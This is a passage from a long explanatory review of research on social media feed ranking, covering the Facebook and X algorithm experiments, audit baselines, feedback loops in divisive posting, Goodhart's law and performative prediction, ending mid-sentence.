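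For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76). The ranked feed would then have had 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. This estimate is rough because it treats two different measures as one. Guess and colleagues classified posts by whether their source had repeatedly been reported for misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites. The estimate also applies the drop to the whole experiment, although nearly six weeks of the experiment came before the election. On the other hand, Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

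Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different under another ranking system. That only partly answers the criticism, which is about changes Facebook made during the study rather than a ranking it might have used.

The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. If the measures removed untrustworthy news from the ranked feed, they made the two feeds more different in this respect, and attitudes still did not diverge. The measures could have made the feeds more alike in other respects, such as incivility. Outsiders can't check this, because Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

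### X in the summer of 2023

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's help. X offered both ranked and unranked feeds in 2023, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after using their assigned feed for an average of seven weeks.

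At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using. This produced two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed switched to the ranked feed, and about half of the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed switched to the chronological one. The rest stayed on their original feed.

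| After seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
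| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows any political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 (not significant) | −0.7 |

Rounding accounts for small mismatches between the columns. None of the effects of switching off was statistically significant.

Switching on X's feed algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD and moved a combined measure of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD to the right. At that size, a random person with the ranked feed would be more conservative than a random person without it about 53% of the time. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called the effects small by the usual conventions but pointed out that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used ranked feeds for years (quoted in Dolan,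 2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

Switching the algorithm on or off had practically no effect on partisanship or affective polarization, which matches the result of the experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to change in a few weeks, while opinions about a news story change more easily.

Switching the algorithm off moved the combined measure of opinions by 0.02 SD, still to the right and not significantly different from zero. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment as in the half that switched the algorithm on. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the reversal should have been easier to detect than the original effect.

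After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers close to those of people who had used it all along. Among the long-time users, 43% prioritized Republican issues, 23% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable and 41% lacked a positive view of Zelensky. You would expect this similarity if the ranked feed had already affected the long-time users. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study and differed in age, race and education, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

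The results suggest that Republicans and independents accounted for the shift while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the study had too few participants to compare political groups reliably. Compliance was also imperfect. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those whose feed the researchers could observe were on the right one.

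### Follows that outlast the algorithm

Switching users from the ranked feed back to a chronological one didn't reverse the change in their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on. The ranked feed shows users posts from activists they don't follow, and some users then follow those activists. After the algorithm is turned off, posts from accounts they don't follow disappear, but these users still see the activists' posts in their chronological feed.

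A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of several hundred participants. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3% more common. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one. News outlets' share was 11% in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological one. The researchers labelled posts by political leaning and account type but did not measure anger, so these figures don't bear directly on the audits of emotional content.

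The researchers then looked at the public lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed a higher proportion of conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed (0.18 SD higher). The two groups did not differ significantly in the proportion of liberal accounts or news outlets they followed, and switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to any kind of account.

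The researchers compared the chronological feeds that people in the two groups would have seen at the end of the experiment. Among those who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, at roughly 24% of the feed compared with 15%. The share from conservative activists was 6 points higher. These differences did not exist before the experiment.

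No participant in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Both Dolan and the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) describe people who kept following the activists after the algorithm was off, as though the researchers had observed this. The researchers inferred it from the chronological feeds of people who were still using the ranked feed, and from the unchanged follow lists of long-time users who switched the algorithm off. The inference is reasonable, since few people prune their follow lists, but returning the first group to the chronological feed would have tested it directly.

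New follows probably don't explain the whole change of opinion. Only about four more people in a hundred followed any conservative account, while seven more lacked a positive view of Zelensky. Some people may have changed their minds after reading strangers' posts in the ranked feed, without following anyone new. That part of the effect might fade once the algorithm is switched off.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to the same posts, for example because they have a stronger desire for control. The difference between switching on and switching off remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other characteristics, but reweighting cannot correct for unmeasured personality traits.

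### What this means for chronological baselines

Milli and colleagues had suggested that Twitter's algorithm influenced the follow lists behind its chronological feed. The X experiment is the first in this literature to measure that influence, and the effect is large enough to change how audits should be interpreted.

Suppose 15% of a new user's chronological feed comes from conservative accounts, compared with 20% of the ranked feed. An audit on the first day would find a gap of 5 points. Seven weeks later, the user's new follows have raised the chronological figure to 24%, as in the experiment, and the ranked feed, which draws on the same follows, now shows 27%. An audit would now find a gap of only 3 points, although the ranked figure is 12 points above the original chronological one. The two ranked-feed figures are invented, but an audit using real figures would also understate the effect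 of ranking.

Milli and colleagues recruited Twitter users in 2023, but the ranking could have been influencing whom those users followed since 2016. The AI-run accounts in the audit by Morosini and colleagues were new, but they have the same problem because they chose whom to follow from X's own suggestions.

Audits probably understate the total effect of ranking on conservative and activist posts on X. They may be about right for news, because seven weeks with the algorithm did not change how many news outlets people followed. Nobody has measured how far off the audits are for angry posts. Activists may well write angrier posts than the average account, in which case the audits understate the effect on anger too, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test this.

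When an experiment switches long-time users of a ranked feed to a chronological one, they keep the follow lists that ranking helped shape. The experiment therefore estimates only the effect of removing the sorting and the posts from accounts they don't follow. It can't show what those users would be like if they had never used a ranked feed.

### How far the two experiments agree

Guess and colleagues tested only switching the algorithm off and found no political effect, and Gauthier and colleagues also found none when they switched it off. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the results were "complementary rather than contradictory". In the same article, Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo,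 said the most significant contribution of Gauthier and colleagues' study was probably the idea that the effects of early exposure persist.

Nobody has tested switching the algorithm on at Facebook or Instagram, so it is unclear whether it would have the same effect there as on X. The direction of the switch is only one of several differences between the Facebook and X experiments. Facebook's feed relied heavily on friends and Groups, while X's ranked feed brought in many strangers, and the proposed mechanism depends on users following strangers. Compared with date order, Facebook's ranking showed less political content in late 2020, while X's showed more in 2023. Facebook also had emergency measures in force for much of its experiment.

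The researchers also asked different questions. Gauthier and colleagues asked about events then in the news, on which opinions may be less settled. If they had measured only partisanship and affective polarization, they would have reported no political effect of switching the algorithm on. That makes it harder to treat the earlier null results as proof that feeds have no influence, though Guess and colleagues did measure some issue attitudes and found no effect on them.

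Outside researchers have mostly praised the X experiment's design and warned against generalizing from it. Quattrociocchi thinks the shift to the right was a by-product of amplifying whatever drew the most engagement, which happened to be conservative content in that place and year. In another country the same ranking might favour the left. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that the study covers only people who already used X often, not newcomers. That gap matters here because newcomers follow the fewest accounts and presumably have the most to pick up from the algorithm.

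Other research on X is consistent with this but doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. Theo Serlin of King's College London told Straight Arrow News (*Social media like X changes your politics*) that people who had used Twitter before Elon Musk bought it became more conservative afterwards, compared with people who had not used it. The ranking could have contributed, but so could changes in moderation or in who was posting. X has also replaced its ranking model since 2023, so neither result necessarily holds for the current feed.

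### What participants posted

Neither experiment has shown whether the ranking changes what ordinary users write. Gauthier and colleagues recorded how often people posted before the study (27% did so at least daily), but their article reports no result on the content of participants' own posts. Princeton SPIA's account of the Facebook and Instagram experiment mentions a fall in activity, without separating posting from liking or commenting or reporting on the tone of what people wrote. If people post less on a chronological feed, they may post fewer hostile things, but the proportion that is hostile could stay the same.

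Even a careful analysis of participants' posts would have tested only half of the learning process, because such an experiment changes the examples participants learn from but not the social rewards they get for posting. Suppose Maria joins and switches to a chronological feed. She now sees fewer angry posts, so she may come to think anger is less normal and write more calmly. But her neighbours still have ranked feeds. If the ranking favours her furious complaints about the buses, it still shows them to more people than her plain notices, and she still gets more likes for them.

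Her neighbours' posts don't change either, which Milli and colleagues note as a limitation of Guess and colleagues' experiment. Iyer and Schroeder add that the friends, politicians and news outlets around participants were still using social media as usual. To change Maria's rewards as well, researchers would have to change the feeds of the people who read her posts. Iyer and Schroeder doubt that anyone could randomly assign whole communities to use a platform or go without it for years. A more modest experiment would change the ranking for a few months for a group of people who mostly follow one another, though it would probably need the platform's cooperation.

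## Has the whole loop been observed, or only its parts?

Researchers have observed the parts of the loop, but apparently nobody has followed the whole loop on a real platform, from a new ranking to a change in what ordinary people write and back to the ranking. In one recent experiment, a ranking and its users influenced each other, but participants could only choose among ten ready-made articles. On LinkedIn and Facebook, researchers changed a ranking and measured what people then posted, but not how the new posts affected the feed.

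### Why changing one person's feed is not enough

In a standard platform experiment, a change to Maria's feed alters neither what her neighbours write nor how many likes her own posts earn.

Statisticians call this problem interference, because one person's treatment affects another person's results. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017) describes how it arises on LinkedIn. Someone whose feed is ranked better likes and shares more, which changes what their connections see, including connections in the control group.

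Suppose a platform gives a new ranking to 1% of its users. Maria has 200 readers, and each of her angry posts gets 40 likes from them. About two of those readers will have the new ranking. If it halves the likes she gets from them, her average falls from 40 likes per post to 39.8. If everyone had the new ranking, she would get 20 likes per post and might start to write differently.

In a blog post on the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, Cunningham (2023) argued that small effects in such experiments are consistent with large aggregate effects. He put the effect of changing Facebook's ranking on affective polarization at less than 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) also challenges the claim that these experiments ruled out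 moderate effects on extremism and polarization, because effects on individuals don't readily scale up where there are feedback loops. The political scientist Kevin Munger called social feedback and the effects on producers "the most important missing piece" of the feed experiment.

These arguments show that a large effect could have escaped the experiments, which is different from showing that there was one.

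### Randomizing whole communities

To observe the whole loop, researchers could randomize whole towns, language communities or countries. They could, for example, take 100 towns and stop counting predicted replies when ranking feeds in half of them. For a year, they would record every post written in each town, the likes it earned and how often the feed showed it. The main result would be the share of posts written that are hostile, because the share of hostile posts people see can change without anyone writing differently. The platform would also have to train a separate prediction model for each half, or reactions from one group of towns would influence the feeds in the other. If the loop works as feared, the difference between the two groups should grow over the months. Researchers could then restore the old ranking in some towns to see whether people's habits changed back.

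Facebook has run experiments of this kind on other questions. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) reports a test involving job adverts, in which Facebook randomized commuting zones, the areas within which people live and travel to work. Applications to jobs that nobody had yet applied for appeared to rise by 71.8% when the company randomized individual users, but by 49.7% when it randomized areas. A likely reason is that both groups of users were looking at the same jobs, so an applicant with the new version could take a first application away from someone with the old one. Randomizing by area also made it possible to measure the effect on employers, who were 17% more likely to post a new job, with a margin of error of 15.7 points.

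Randomizing areas gives less precise estimates than randomizing users, because there are far fewer commuting zones than people. In Facebook's experiments, the margin of error for applications was 17.8 points when it randomized areas and 5.1 when it randomized users. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) describes two further difficulties. Social networks don't divide neatly into clusters, so different ways of dividing them can give different results. Some changes also alter the connections between users, which makes the design impossible. Changing how a feed is ranked may do this, since people on X followed new accounts after switching the algorithm on. Countries are easier to separate than towns, but there are too few of them for precise estimates, and they differ in many ways besides their feeds.

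### What people posted after a ranking changed

A less demanding design randomizes one author at a time and changes the feeds of that author's readers. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019) used it on LinkedIn in *Feedback Shaping* to test whether getting more reactions leads people to post more.

The researchers first built a model that predicts whether someone will post in the coming week from the reactions they received in the past month, along with other information. Each additional reaction raised the probability by less than the one before. People who visited the site about once a month were more sensitive to reactions than daily visitors. They then added a term to the ranking score: the chance that the reader would react, multiplied by the estimated effect of one more reaction on the author. This change ranked posts higher when a reaction was likely to encourage their author.

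An earlier, simpler version of this term increased the number of authors who came back to post again by 5.3%, compared with a ranking without it. Compared with that earlier version, the new one increased reshares by 12% and the number of weekly commenters by 3%. It also increased returning authors by 3.5%, but that gain was not statistically significant. Several of the significant results only just passed the usual threshold, and LinkedIn was evaluating its own product. Still, this is good field evidence that a ranking can affect how much ordinary people post by changing the reactions they get. Tu and colleagues did not examine what people wrote, so users could have become more active without becoming ruder or more polite.

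*Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (Berry and Taylor, 2017) examined what people wrote. In the summer of 2016, Facebook varied the order of comments under posts on large public Pages for 25.9 million people. For each pairing of a person and a post, it randomly chose whether to show the newest comments first or rank comments by the feedback they had received. Professional raters had scored a sample of comments on whether they added to the conversation, and the researchers trained software to predict those scores.

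Ranking by feedback raised the average predicted quality of the comments people saw from 0.20 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1, partly by pushing down comments that contained only a friend's name, which people write to alert the friend to a post. The comments people then wrote were 50% more likely to count as high quality. The number of comments stayed about the same, and people who had previously written poor comments and people who had written good ones both improved, so the ranking seems to have changed how people wrote and not just who took part. Berry and Taylor attribute this mainly to learning norms from strangers.

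Contrary to the usual worry, a ranking based on reactions improved what people wrote. This result may not carry over to anger. The raters were told to mark down aggressive language, but a furious comment with an original argument could still score well. Ranking comments by other people's feedback also differs from predicting what each reader will react to.

Berry and Taylor deliberately kept the loop out of their experiment. They distinguish how well a ranking sorts existing comments from which new comments it would prompt, the second of which would feed the loop. They showed different readers of the same post different orders, so both rankings drew on the same pool of comments and the researchers could measure the first effect without the second.

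Tech Policy Press' *After the Meta 2020 US Elections Research Partnership* reports that in the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, people who kept the ranked feed were more likely to post about politics and voting than those who got the chronological one, although they saw less political content. This suggests that ranking can affect what people post about, but the result doesn't show whether it affects their tone.

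None of these studies measured whether ordinary people's posts became more or less hostile after a platform changed its ranking for everyone, so field evidence on the central question is very thin. The closest evidence comes from European political parties that told Facebook employees they had become more negative, but parties are not ordinary users. Facebook could have compared the comments people wrote before and after its January 2018 ranking change, but published accounts of the leaked documents describe no such comparison for ordinary users.

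### A working loop with ten articles

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, by Jacopo D'Ignazi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which each person's choices changed the ranking that the next person saw. The researchers first measured how people respond to a ranking that doesn't change. They recruited 432 Americans online and, for each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), showed them ten news articles about a single event in random order. Two articles came from outlets at each of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right. Participants chose one article to read and then said whether they would like it, share it, both or neither on social media.

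People were 9% more likely to click an article than an otherwise equal one directly below it, which makes them about 2.2 times as likely to click the top article as the bottom one. They also preferred articles that matched their own position. Centrists chose these twice as often as chance would predict, and people at the extremes about 1.5 times as often. People at the extremes were the most willing to like or share what they had read (50% on the left and 47% on the right, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else).

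D'Ignazi and colleagues put these figures into a simulation with two settings. The first, *η* (eta), is the weight of a like or share. A click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a like or share after the click adds another *η*. The second, *λ* (lambda), is the degree of personalization. At 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and at 1, left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each see a ranking based only on their own group's choices. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with 250 simulated readers per run.

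They tracked audience extremism, the average distance of the clicked articles from the political centre. They also tracked audience polarization, the gap between the average position of the articles that right-wing readers click and the average for left-wing readers. Both measures rose whenever either setting rose, and personalization generally had the larger effect.

They then ran the loop with 1,534 new participants. They kept 24 separate rankings, three for each combination of topic and condition, and about 250 people chose from each in turn. In the neutral condition, everyone choosing from a ranking saw the same order, based on clicks alone. In the other, the order was fully personalized and a like or share added 100 points.

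| Average place in the list (1 = top) | Extreme left article | Centrist article | Extreme right article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ranking, all readers | 6.0 | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Personalized ranking, left-wing readers | 4.1 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Personalized ranking, right-wing readers | 7.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

With the personalized ranking, left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more, and clicks on centrist articles fell by about 15% to 20%. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly. Extremism increased on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change, and polarization increased on all but gender policies.

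The statistical case is weaker than these results suggest. Once an early reader moves an article up the ranking, later readers are more likely to choose it, so clicks within one ranking are not independent. The fairest comparison would treat each ranking as one observation, but three per condition for each topic are too few for a significance test. The researchers found the same pattern of significant results when they grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The simulation's predictions also matched the experiment, with a correlation of 0.88 for both measures.

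The experiment changed personalization and the weight on likes at the same time, and to extreme values, so only the simulation separates their effects. Participants had to choose one article and only said what they would like or share. Most importantly for the loop, they didn't write anything or receive likes. The ten articles never changed. The experiment therefore shows only how readers with strong views can change what milder readers on their side click on.

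### A model of readers, likes and the truth

The theory behind the experiment comes from *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025), and two of its three authors also worked on the experiment. In their model, people want to learn a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their starting beliefs form a bell curve around the truth, and news articles are spread around it too.

Each person chooses an article to click on, seeing only its place in the ranking and whether it is broadly on their side. Most prefer their own side. They then decide whether to highlight the article, which stands for liking or sharing it. Only some people ever highlight, and they do so only when an article is close to what they already believe. People with extreme beliefs are more likely to be highlighters. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance of being one is zero for someone exactly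 in the middle, 39% at one standard deviation from the middle, and 86% at two.

The platform makes only one choice, the weight *η* on a highlight. In the long run, the clicks on articles with a given message follow a simple rule:

clicks ∝ (1 + *η* × expected highlights) × number of such articles

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article close to the truth has expected highlights of 0.02 and an article well to one side has 0.10. If *η* is 0, the articles get equal traffic. If *η* is 10, the factors are 1.2 and 2.0. If *η* is 100, they are 3 and 11, so the one-sided article gets almost four times the traffic. This happens because the platform counts highlights, and people with moderate beliefs give few of them, even though the platform doesn't favour either message.

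A higher *η* benefits the company by increasing total clicks and highlights. It also increases misinformation, which the model defines as the average distance between the truth and what people read, and polarization, the distance between what the two sides read. In the researchers' simulations, raising *η* from 0 to 100 increased the misinformation index from 2.4 to 3.6 and the polarization index from 1.8 to 2.8. A company that cared only about engagement would set *η* as high as possible, while one that cared only about reducing misinformation and polarization would set it near zero. Germano and colleagues suggest that a tax on highlights would push a company towards a lower *η*. Personalization also increases engagement and polarization but barely affects misinformation.

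These results depend on the assumption that people with extreme beliefs highlight more. Most people's beliefs are close to the truth, so if everyone were equally likely to highlight, a higher weight would move readers towards the truth and reduce both misinformation and polarization. Germano and colleagues support their assumption with research on ten million American Facebook users, in which shares of political news clustered at the two extremes. Shares of sport and entertainment did not, so the model gives no reason to expect the same harm there.

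As in the experiment, nobody in the model writes anything. Likes affect what people read, but no author learns from them.

#### Survey evidence from 2018

Germano and colleagues also looked for the predicted effects after Facebook increased the weights of comments and shares in January 2018. That change reached everyone at once, which avoids the weakness of individual randomization but leaves no unaffected Facebook users for comparison. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups' answers changed over the same period.

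The paper uses Italian surveys from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. After the update, the share of internet users who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to the other group, from an overall level of 36%. In the United States, the share rose by 7.2 points among Facebook users relative to users of other social media, from an overall level of 19%. Affective polarization also rose in Italy. The paper's text puts that effect at 0.9 SD, but the figures in its table imply about 0.12 SD.

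The Italian survey did not ask about Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. The result held when the researchers left out January to March, but an election can affect opinions for months afterwards. The American surveys were irregular, with only three before the update and three after. The findings fit the model but do not show that the ranking caused the change. They also concern what people believed, not what they posted.

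### How fast could divisive posts spread?

Since no study gives a growth rate for the full loop, a toy calculation has to assume one. Suppose that 5% of a community's posts are divisive and that these posts always earn more likes than the others. In each round, authors see what earned more and shift towards it. The odds of a divisive post are the divisive share divided by the rest, and they grow like this:

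new odds = old odds × (reward ratio)^0.1

The power of 0.1 sets how strongly authors respond to likes. At 0, they would ignore them, and at 1, a post that earned twice as many likes would double its odds in one round. The table uses a reward ratio of 2 for readers who are twice as likely to react to divisive posts, and a ratio of 6 for a ranking that enlarges that difference, as in the earlier example of calm and angry posts.

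| Round | Divisive share if they earn twice as much | Divisive share if they earn six times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 11% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 24% |
| 20 | 17% | 65% |

After ten rounds, the odds have grown by a factor equal to the reward ratio. They start at 5 to 95, or 0.053, and reach 0.105 in one community and 0.316 in the other, which are shares of 9.5% and 24%. After one round, the two communities are only about half a percentage point apart, so a short experiment could easily miss a difference that later becomes large.

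The growth depends on authors responding to the same reward gap in every round. If they respond once and then settle, a sixfold reward would raise a 5% share to only about 5.4%, based on Brady and colleagues' estimate of 2% to 3% per doubling of likes. The calculation gives a share from 5.4% to 24% after ten rounds, depending on whether the effect compounds, and nobody has measured whether it does.

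Even if it does compound, several things could slow or stop it:

- Satiation. Readers may tire of arguments as they become common. If the sixfold advantage shrinks as divisive posts spread and vanishes when they reach 20%, growth stops there. Authors may also tire of likes, as Tu and colleagues' finding about diminishing returns suggests.
- Blocking and reporting. These lower a post's score and so reduce its author's rewards. If they cut the sixfold advantage to threefold, the share after ten rounds is 14% instead of 24%.
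- Reputational cost. Maria's extra likes may not be worth a quarrel with her sister. If the cost cancels the gain for most people, the share stays near 5%, and the few who don't mind the cost write most of the divisive posts.
- Departing users. If the people who enjoy arguments leave, divisive posts lose their audience. But if people leave because they dislike the arguments, the feed gets worse. Losing a fifth of the calm posts would raise the divisive share from 5% to about 6% before anyone had learned anything.

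## In what sense is the feed a machine-learning system optimizing a proxy?

The rankings in these experiments and models all optimize for engagement, which is a proxy for what people want from a feed. Readers want a feed that is worth their time. The public also has an interest in what the feed shows, since a post that one reader enjoys may insult many other people. The ranking formula includes neither goal, so it serves readers only to the extent that the posts they engage with are also the ones they value.

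### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control, a remark that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. A feed can go wrong through at least three of them.

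The proxy may never have matched the goal. People often reply to posts they object to, and a ranking that gives weight to replies counts those objections as interest. Epstein and colleagues measured the resulting gap between X's ranking and its readers' values. Better predictions wouldn't close this gap, because a model that forecast every reply perfectly would put objectionable posts on top more reliably.

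The proxy may also match the goal in most cases and fail in the few that a ranking picks out. Suppose a reader's inventory holds 1,000 posts. For 980 of them, engagement equals value to the reader, and both are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other 20 are infuriating posts with a value of 1 and an engagement of 12.

| Posts the reader sees | Average value |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 4.9 |
| Top 500 by engagement | 7.3 |
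| Top 100 by engagement | 7.9 |
| Top 30 by engagement | 4.0 |
| Top 20 by engagement | 1.0 |

Engagement predicts value very well across this inventory, and mild selection for it improves the feed. But Twitter chose from about 1,500 candidate posts, and people viewed about 30 in a session. Under selection that strict, this reader would get more value from random posts than from those chosen for engagement.

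*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out when this happens. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which doing so harms the goal. The strong form can apply when very large gaps between measure and goal are not too rare, as with the 20 infuriating posts.

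Finally, people may change their behaviour to influence the ranking. Some authors write ragebait, and some readers like songs they hate in order to steer their recommendations. This is the failure that turns ranking into a feedback loop. If the people who wrote the 20 infuriating posts notice how well those posts did, next month's inventory may contain 40.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

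A company with better intentions could still run into the problem. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that cares only about its users' happiness but can observe only what they do. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the post on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

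The outcome depends on four quantities. The average value of a post to the reflective self is *v*, and the value of whatever the user could be doing instead is *W*. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. A post appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, which the researchers call "moreishness", after the pull of one more potato chip.

expected value of a session = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

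expected length of a session = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user is glad to see. The second covers later posts, when the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. Suppose that for Tom *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform gradually picks posts that leave him wanting more.

| Chance that a post appeals to the impulsive self | Posts per session | Value to the reflective self |
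|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the value of a session falls to zero. In the last row, Tom expects, on reflection, that a session will do more harm than good, so he stops opening the app. A company watching session lengths would see them grow steadily until he suddenly left.

Tom's sessions would also lengthen from 5 posts to 8 if the platform found posts that held his considered interest for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.875 without any moreishness. Their value would then rise from 5 to 8, whereas lengthening them to 8 posts through moreishness cut it to 2. The company can't tell from session lengths which of these it has done.

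Moreish posts can also be better, and in another of the researchers' examples value and moreishness rise together. With Tom's numbers, and *v* rising from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, his sessions are most valuable at about 6 posts. They are longest at between 14 and 15 posts, where their value is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value up to about 6 posts and a bad one after that. Kleinberg and colleagues compare platforms to a party host who refills any bowl that empties, which serves guests better when the bowl holds salad than when it holds chips.

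The model simplifies a good deal by drawing every post independently from the same source and ignoring any effect of posts on a user's tastes. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, a judgment that no data could confirm. It does offer one explanation for why people on Twitter spent more time with the ranked feed even though, in the audit by Milli and colleagues, they wanted its posts only slightly more than those in the chronological feed.

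### A test with films and Facebook feeds

If people's quick choices differ from their considered ones, an algorithm that learns from the quick ones should pick up preferences that people don't endorse. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this for one such preference, favouring people from one's own group.

The researchers first asked 981 people online to pick four films from 42, each with a stranger's review. They attached names to the reviews at random, so a name could suggest the reviewer's race and gender but carried no information about the film. Some participants had five minutes and a fast-moving countdown, while others had fifteen minutes and were told that was plenty. The rushed group chose films recommended by someone like themselves 3.1 percentage points more often than other films. For the unhurried group, the difference was 1.4 points and only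 marginally significant.

The researchers then trained a separate algorithm on each group's choices. The one trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, and the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, own-group preference was not statistically significant in either condition. It was slightly larger among unhurried participants (0.8 points) than rushed ones (0.5), the reverse of what the theory predicts. The algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. This is partly because an algorithm predicts the same click rate for all similar items, so individual quirks average out. If one group's posts have even a slightly higher predicted rate, the ranking can place all of them above comparable posts from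 the other group.

To see whether anything similar happens on a real platform, the researchers held video calls with 662 American Facebook users, who shared their screens and rated friends' posts among the first 60 in their feeds. Among posts that a user wanted to see equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than those by other friends. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They detected no difference in either country in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. That fits the theory, since people in a separate survey said they thought harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

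The comparison between the two lists is the weakest part of the evidence. The lists differ in many ways besides how carefully people choose. The researchers also asked participants how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was, so the two ratings measure different things.

A smaller result bears more directly on engagement as a proxy. For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. Own-group friends had written 44.7% of the ten posts participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in their feeds and 59.9% of the last ten they had engaged with. Engagement was more skewed toward own-group friends than stated wishes were, but some of that skew must come from the feed, because people can react only to what they see. The result concerns who wrote a post, so it doesn't show that the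 same gap exists for anger.

### Predictions that change their own data

Goodhart's law compares a measure with a goal. A related theory asks what happens to the data when people put a prediction to use.

Machine learning usually assumes that its data come from a fixed source. Let *Z* be one recorded case, such as a reader, a post and whether the reader replied. Let *θ* (theta) stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let *ℓ(Z; θ)* be the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about that case. Training looks for the *θ* with the smallest average loss:

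minimize the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D

Here *D* is the distribution of cases, meaning how common each kind of case is. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study situations in which *D* depends on the model. Their example is a bank that judges a borrower to be risky, charges a high interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative and write the distribution as *D(θ)*, the cases that result when someone uses model *θ*:

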